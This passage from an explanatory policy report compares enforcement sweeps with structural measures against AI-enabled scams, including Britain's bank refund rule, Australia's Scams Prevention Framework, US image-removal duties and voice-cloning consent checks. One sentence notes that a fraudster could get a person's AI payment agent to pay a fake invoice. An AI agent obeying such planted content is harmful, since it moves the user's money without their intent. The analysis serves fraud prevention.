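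Most federal defendants plead guilty or are found guilty. In mortgage fraud cases that ended between fiscal 2009 and 2011, prosecutors reported guilty outcomes for 1,494 of 1,613 defendants, or 93 percent. The inspector general did not verify the figures, and prosecutors considered the database incomplete. If the same rate applied to a sweep with 800 newly charged defendants, about 60 would not be convicted. Some of them would be guilty people whom prosecutors couldn't convict, but an announcement that names all 800 presents the 60 in the same way as the rest.

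Steve Kramer's acquittal over the cloned Biden voice shows that a defendant can admit the act and still not be guilty of the crime charged. Charges can also fail because officials change their minds about the law. Starting in February 2025, the SEC dismissed seven crypto cases brought under its previous leaders, including those against Coinbase and Binance. The companies faced public accusations until the cases were dismissed, though the dismissals don't show that they did nothing wrong.

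An agency can reduce this harm without giving up publicity. When it files charges, it could describe the scheme and how investigators detected it, and save the defendants' names for press releases about convictions. Names would still appear in public court records, and victims sometimes need to know whom to avoid. But a scammer who reads that investigators traced a cloned voice through a phone company learns about the risk even if the press release doesn't name the suspect.

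Sweeps can also discourage lawful conduct, much as Rajasthan's checkpoints apparently kept some sober drivers away. White acknowledged a similar worry that if the SEC too readily punished company directors and others whose job is to prevent misconduct, capable people might refuse the work. She answered that the agency would not charge anyone who had asked hard questions and looked for warning signs. That reassures people only if they trust the agency to recognize a good effort after something has gone wrong.

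AI sellers face the same uncertainty. If 100 companies advertise an AI feature, 20 of them falsely, a sweep might lead 15 of the dishonest companies to drop the claim, along with 10 honest ones that can't afford a lawyer to review it. The share of false claims would fall from 20 percent to about 7 percent, which would help customers, but ten useful products would become harder to find. The honest companies that dropped the claim would probably be small ones competing with larger firms that can pay for the review. The FTC could avoid some of this loss by explaining what kind of test would support a common claim, so that honest companies could run it and keep their advertisements.

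## Would structural measures do more against AI scams?

Structural measures probably do more than sweeps against scams that end in an ordinary bank transfer. After Britain made banks refund scam victims, losses through its main bank transfer system fell by about a fifth, though some scammers seem to have switched to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Most of the other measures are too new to judge, and scammers can easily avoid the consent checks on voice cloning.

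Like Medicare's approval rule for ambulance rides, these measures don't depend on frightening anyone. But firms have to carry them out, and they may not do so unless it is profitable or someone forces them to.

### Britain makes banks pay

A mother fooled by a clone of her son's voice sends the money herself, so her bank sees the right password and what looks like a normal transfer. The British call this authorised push payment (APP) fraud. Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund consumers, very small businesses and charities that lose money this way, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. They can deduct up to £100, and can refuse a customer who ignored warnings or was otherwise careless.

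Requiring banks to refund scam victims takes nothing from the scammers, so it reduces fraud only if it gives banks a reason to stop more payments. Suppose a bank's customers lose £10 million a year to scams, and a £2 million monitoring system would prevent half of that. If the bank voluntarily refunds a fifth of losses, the system saves it only £1 million and isn't worth buying. If the bank has to refund half of all losses, the system saves it £2.5 million.

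Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned, covers the rule's first year. The economists used data from 19 firms that handle 95 percent of transfers through Faster Payments, the main British system for instant transfers. They compared losses after October 2024 with losses in 2023:

monthly losses = base level + b × (1 if the rule is in force, otherwise 0) + summer adjustment

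The adjustment is needed because losses peak every summer. The estimate of b was about −£6 million a month, so losses were £73 million a year, or 21 percent, lower than in 2023.

This before-and-after comparison has no control group because the rule applied to every firm at once. Frontier Economics argued that the rule was a key cause of the decline, since fraud fell most where the rule cost firms most. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size reduced it by 52 to 94 percent, while the five that had received the least reduced it by 23 percent at most. This is decent evidence, but firms with unusually high fraud in 2023 might have improved anyway.

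Victims benefited. For every £100 they lost before the rule, banks refunded £54. Afterward, losses fell to about £79, and banks refunded 65 percent of that, or £51. Victims' own losses dropped from £46 to £28, while the banks' refund bill hardly changed. The 65 percent covers all confirmed scams, but PSR (2026) reports that firms returned 88 percent of the money in claims that the rule covered.

The banks did pay more for fraud checks, claims handling and reporting. Frontier Economics also considered how much fraud had moved to foreign accounts, which the rule doesn't cover:

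| Effect per year | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Measured fall in scam losses | +£73 million |
| Likely fall in scams that victims hadn't yet reported | +£18 million |
| Extra costs for banks and payment firms | −£44 million to −£56 million |
| Rise in scam payments to foreign accounts, if the rule caused all of it | −£39 million |
| Net benefit | −£4 million to +£8 million |

If all the growth in foreign payments was displacement, which is a pessimistic assumption, the rule may therefore have only about broken even. The calculation also leaves out the distress victims were spared and any growth in fraud the rule prevented. In Ireland, which has no comparable rule, APP scams grew from 35 percent of payment fraud by value in 2024 to more than 45 percent, according to The Dublin Channel's *Bank watchdog demands tougher action on scams*. But that share could have grown because other kinds of payment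 fraud declined.

### Why British fraud totals still rose

The banking association UK Finance reported that APP losses rose by 19 percent in 2025, to £576.4 million (Seers (2026)). This is compatible with Frontier Economics' result because UK Finance counts a scam when a bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counted it when the victim paid. Victims of investment scams can take 18 months to report them, so many of the claims in the 2025 total probably concerned payments made before the rule.

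The delay is a less convincing explanation for the latest figures. APP cases rose another 25 percent in the first half of 2026, to 138,345, and losses rose 22 percent, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). About 69 percent of these cases were purchase scams, such as payments for goods that never arrive, which buyers usually notice within weeks. But the PSR counted about 58,400 claims eligible for a refund in the first quarter of 2026, 6 percent fewer than in the third quarter of 2025. Much of the recent growth may therefore be in payments outside the rule, such as international ones, but the early improvement may also have partly worn off.

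AI is one possible reason for the growth. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* (2026) quotes UK Finance as saying that AI created a "lower barrier for entry" for criminals in 2025. Britain's fraud-reporting agency recorded a 370 percent increase in reports that named AI as an enabler, according to RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*. Like the FBI's count, the agency's may partly reflect greater awareness.

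Cryptocurrency is the largest gap in the rule. Scam payments to crypto exchanges grew from around £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025. The growth began in early 2023, well before the rule, so displacement can explain only part of it. Still, when a scammer asks for cryptocurrency, the victim has no right to a refund and the bank has less reason to intervene.

AI assistants that pay bills may open another gap. The rule protects people who are tricked into authorizing a payment. If a fraudster instead gets a person's AI agent to pay a fake invoice, it isn't clear who should bear the loss.

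Critics also feared that refunds would make people careless or encourage false claims. There is little sign of either so far. Banks rejected only about 3 percent of claims for carelessness and 0.5 percent of claims by value as false. Some banks, however, said that carelessness was hard to prove and suspected more false claims than they could reject. In a January 2025 survey, only 24 percent of consumers knew about the rule, so most had no reason to change their behavior. The risk could grow as more people learn that they will probably get their money back.

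### Does naming the worst banks work?

The evaluation also covered a policy based on publicity. Since October 2023, the PSR has published figures showing how much fraud passes through each large bank and how much of it the bank refunds. Banks used the figures to compare themselves with rivals, but said the figures weren't a main reason for investing in fraud prevention. Frontier Economics found no clear evidence that customers left banks with poor figures.

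OSHA's press releases had a much larger effect, apparently because workers could pressure their employers. Most bank customers never expect to be scammed, so news about a badly performing bank gives them little reason to leave.

### Delays and checks before the money leaves

Scammers often insist on urgency because a victim who has time to phone a relative can discover the lie. A British law that also took effect in October 2024 lets banks hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. British banks also check whether the name the payer enters matches the name on the receiving account.

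There seems to be no estimate of how much fraud the delays prevent. Frontier Economics excluded both the delay law and the name check from its evaluation. The delay law began in the same month as the refund rule, so it may have caused some of the 21 percent fall. The two measures also work together, since a bank that must refund a victim has more reason to use its power to delay payments.

An Australian case shows how simple a useful check can be. A scammer e-mailed the trustees of a retirement fund payment instructions with one bank's logo but another bank's account details. The trustees took the instructions to a branch of Bendigo and Adelaide Bank, which sent A$475,000. Checking the bank code would have revealed the mismatch, even if AI had written a flawless e-mail and copied the logo, because AI can't change which bank a code belongs to. In April 2026, the Australian Financial Complaints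 Authority ordered the bank to refund the money, according to Mallesons' *Countdown to the SPF* (2026).

The delays also affect honest customers. A family could lose the house they are buying if the bank holds the deposit for three days. British banks seem to have concentrated their checks on riskier payments, such as those to crypto exchanges or foreign accounts, and use of Faster Payments kept growing.

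### Australia's duties for platforms and phone companies

British banks complain that they pay for scams that begin elsewhere. In the first half of 2026, 58 percent of authorized push payment (APP) fraud cases began on online platforms and 16 percent on phone networks, and each accounted for a third of the losses. UK Finance wants platforms to verify sellers and help pay for fraud prevention. Its members would benefit from sharing the cost, but they can't remove deepfake advertisements from other companies' websites.

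Australia plans to give all three industries duties of their own. Parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025, and most of its obligations begin on March 31, 2027. Firms could face civil penalties of up to A$50 million per violation, and victims could sue for damages, according to Gilbert + Tobin (2026).

Australian Treasury's *Guide to Scams Prevention Framework rules and sector codes consultation* (2026) sets out what the draft codes require:

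- Banks would have to identify payments with a high risk of being scams and act before the money becomes impossible to recover.
- Platforms would have to verify new users and advertisers, and check advertisements before publishing them. They would also have to check the licenses of firms that advertise financial services.
- Phone companies would have to treat bulk text messages and the use of Australian numbers from abroad as high-risk services.

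Advertiser verification could stop a scammer from opening a new account under an invented name and promoting an investment with a fake celebrity video. The scammer could get around it by hijacking an honest company's account or paying someone to lend an identity. The Treasury therefore wants platforms to verify advertisers again when their contact details change. A stolen or borrowed identity also costs money and may leave a trail for investigators.

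The draft rules would cover a platform only if it averages at least 200,000 active Australian users a month and belongs to a group with more than A$1 billion in global revenue. This spares start-ups an expensive burden, but a popular service below the revenue threshold would have no duty to check its advertisers, and scammers could move there.

The government also wants firms to refund verified losses below A$3,000 automatically, according to Australian Treasury (2026). The median reported loss in 2025 was A$400, but the average among reports with a loss was about A$7,900, so automatic refunds would help most victims but cover only a small part of the money lost. Broker News' *Australia's scam crackdown just got mandatory* reports that smaller banks warn criminals could exploit the refunds. The A$3,000 limit reduces the gain from each false claim, but a gang could use AI-generated evidence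 to file many. Consumer groups consider automatic refunds essential for people who can't manage a long dispute, and want the codes to state exactly what firms must do (Consumer Action, 2026).

The most obvious weakness so far is the delay of more than two years between the passage of the law and the start of its main duties. Reported scam losses rose by 7.8 percent in 2025, to A$2.18 billion. Consumer Action's *Wrong direction* (2026) accused the government of leaving the framework "gathering dust".

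If losses keep falling after March 2027, that won't by itself show that the framework works, because they were already falling. Losses in 2025 were almost 30 percent below their peak, and in early 2026, reports and losses on the government's Scamwatch service were about 17 percent lower than a year before (National Anti-Scam Centre (2026)). Counts of reports can also mislead. Reports of scam texts fell by 62 percent in 2025, even though losses to them rose.

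### Removing intimate images within 48 hours

Under the US TAKE IT DOWN Act, websites and apps that host users' content must let victims report intimate images shared without their consent. They must remove an image, including a deepfake, and its copies within 48 hours of a valid request (Hays Post's *FTC* (2026)). The FTC began enforcing this duty in May 2026 and sent warning letters to a dozen websites, according to Newsroom America (2026). The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains that victims can report a platform that misses the deadline.

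Removing videos addresses a problem that arrests leave unsolved, because a victim can demand a video's removal even if nobody identifies who made it. In South Korea, police recorded fewer deepfake cases in 2026 while the regulator received more videos.

But the victim has to find the image first, and classmates may save copies well before the 48 hours are up. The law mainly limits how long an image stays available. It might also discourage someone who wants a large audience, but a boy who sends a picture to five friends as a joke doesn't need it to stay online.

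A short deadline can also harm people who post lawful images, because a platform that fears penalties may delete a reported picture without checking whether the complaint is true. Penalties for knowingly false requests and a quick way to appeal would reduce this problem, though they would require more staff. There seems to be no published data yet on how quickly platforms respond or how many requests are false.

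### Checks by AI providers

A voice-cloning company could prevent some fraud before anyone makes a call. The weakest safeguard is a box that users tick to declare they have permission to copy the voice. A better one is for the company to ask the speaker to read aloud a sentence it has just chosen, then compare that recording with the voice sample. A scammer who has only a clip from social media can't supply the recording unless he makes it with another company's cloning tool.

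In early 2025, Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, tried to clone voices from existing recordings with six commercial products. Four of them had no technical check that the speaker had consented and relied on the user's word. The products may have improved since then. But a scammer needs only one product that doesn't check, so if five companies have strict policies, scammers may just use the sixth company's product.

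Consent checks can also exclude honest users. Someone who has lost the ability to speak may want to restore their voice from old family videos, but can't read a consent statement aloud. A company could let a doctor or relative confirm the request, although scammers could then pose as that doctor or relative.

A banned user can open another account, as with the account removals in West Africa. Bans also tend to come late. ElevenLabs suspended the account behind the cloned Biden voice only after voters had received the calls. A ban is more useful if the company also passes its records to the police. Some people arrested for making child sexual abuse material with the chatbot Grok, for instance, came to the authorities' attention through reports from X, the social network on which Grok runs (Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn, 2026).

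Provider checks don't work on a model that a scammer has downloaded. The developer can't add a consent check to his copy, close his account or see what he does with it. Cloning a voice also takes much less computing power than running a capable chatbot, so an ordinary computer may be enough. Provider checks will therefore probably stop casual users more often than professionals.

Governments can also ban a type of tool. Minnesota prohibited "nudification" technology in 2026, and xAI, the company behind Grok, sued to block the law. Masnick (2026) thinks people should shun such apps but considers the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. A narrower ban on services that advertise nudification would be easier to defend in court, but it would miss general image editors that can also do it.

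### How these measures compare with sweeps

| Measure | Whom it covers | How soon it works | Who pays | Burden on honest people | How offenders can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement sweep | People investigators find, and others who take fright | After months or years of investigation | Taxpayers | Small for most, severe for the wrongly accused | New name or country, better hiding |
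| British refund rule | Scammers who need a domestic transfer | About ten months from final rules to start | Banks, perhaps also their customers | Questions and held payments | Cryptocurrency, foreign accounts |
| Australian advertiser checks | Advertisers on large platforms | Two years after the law passed | Platforms, perhaps also advertisers | Paperwork and delays, especially for small firms | Hijacked accounts, exempt platforms |
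| US image removal | Images that victims find and report | Up to 48 hours after a request | Platforms | Some lawful images deleted | Reposting, private sharing |
| Voice-cloning consent checks | Customers of companies that check | As soon as a company adds them | AI companies | An extra step, and exclusion of some disabled users | Other providers, downloaded models |

The greatest advantage of structural measures is their coverage. The refund rule affected around 40,000 scam payments a month without anyone having to identify a scammer, while the American crackdown of 2026 reached just over 800 defendants in eight months. Those defendants may each have had many victims, though, and prison stops a person from trying other kinds of fraud.

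British firms spent roughly 60 to 77 pence for each £1 reduction in scam losses. No comparable figure exists for the sweeps against AI scams, because nobody knows how much they reduced losses. Sweeps could be cheaper, especially those that seize billions of dollars.

Structural measures burden many people who have done nothing wrong. Some British firms warned that banks might drop customers in risky trades or close accounts that look suspicious, and that smaller payment companies might struggle. One company's refund costs rose by an amount equal to 2.6 percent of its revenue. Frontier Economics found no clear sign that firms had left the market, but one year is too short to rule it out. Australia's draft codes sensibly require firms to undo a block as soon as practicable once they determine that an activity isn't a scam.

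Both raids and structural measures can push scams elsewhere. When police raided compounds in Cambodia, scammers took their equipment to Vietnam. When British banks tightened their checks, scam payments to foreign accounts rose from £21 million to £60 million a year, but that increase was only about half the measured fall in domestic losses. A partial barrier can still reduce fraud if the alternatives are less convenient. For example, many victims don't have a crypto account and may become suspicious when a stranger tells them to open one.

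### Using sweeps to make the rules work

Sweeps and structural measures can achieve together what neither would achieve alone. Take the invented scammer who works alone with AI, with yearly takings of $120,000, costs of $20,000 and an 8 percent chance of a $400,000 penalty:

| What changes | Gain after costs | Expected penalty | Does he continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100,000 | $32,000 | Yes |
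| A sweep doubles the risk he perceives to 16 percent | $100,000 | $64,000 | Yes |
| Banks stop a third of the payments | $60,000 | $32,000 | Yes |
| Both | $60,000 | $64,000 | No |

Rules also need enforcement, because a firm that ignores them saves money. The FCC's robocall database accepted companies that gave false information. A consent check is likewise worthless if nobody tests it. In June 2026, an Australian court ordered HSBC to pay A$35 million over failures that included weak controls against unauthorized payments, under a law that predates the new framework. Such a penalty may also influence other banks.

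A sweep could target companies that many scams rely on, such as payment firms, advertising platforms and sellers of phone numbers. Spam researchers found that three banks handled nearly all the payments they traced. Scam money in Britain was also concentrated before the refund rule, when the worst payment firms received 25 to 40 times as much of it, relative to their total payments, as the best. An agency that brought cases against the ten worst firms on the same day could affect thousands of scammers, including those in countries that refuse to arrest them.

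Better data will make such targets easier to choose. The PSR plans to publish figures at the end of 2026 on which platforms scammers use to find victims. Its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation on the refund policy for December. In the United States, the FTC is considering rules on how platforms optimize advertisements that impersonate businesses or government agencies. If a platform's software shows scam ads to the people most likely to click on them, a rule against doing so would affect every scammer who advertises there.

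Australia already runs something like a sweep against shared services. Its "fusion cells" bring companies and agencies together for a limited time to work on one type of scam. The cell on job scams shared information that led Meta to remove about 29,000 accounts, and referred 836 crypto wallets used by scammers to exchanges for investigation.

Ordinary prosecutions are still needed for conduct that the new rules leave out. Australia intends to exclude misleading claims by legitimate businesses from its definition of a scam because other laws already cover them. A software company that exaggerates its AI would therefore fall under consumer protection law, much as it would in the United States. Payment checks are unlikely to stop customers from buying a real product that doesn't do what the advertisement promised.

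The TAKE IT DOWN Act could be used to test how well a sweep enforces a structural rule. The FTC could send its next round of warning letters to a random subset of suspect websites, then submit test requests to all the suspect sites and measure how many images are removed within 48 hours. If the warned sites respond faster than the others, the letters work. If the unwarned sites also speed up, but only after the FTC announces the letters, the publicity probably works too.
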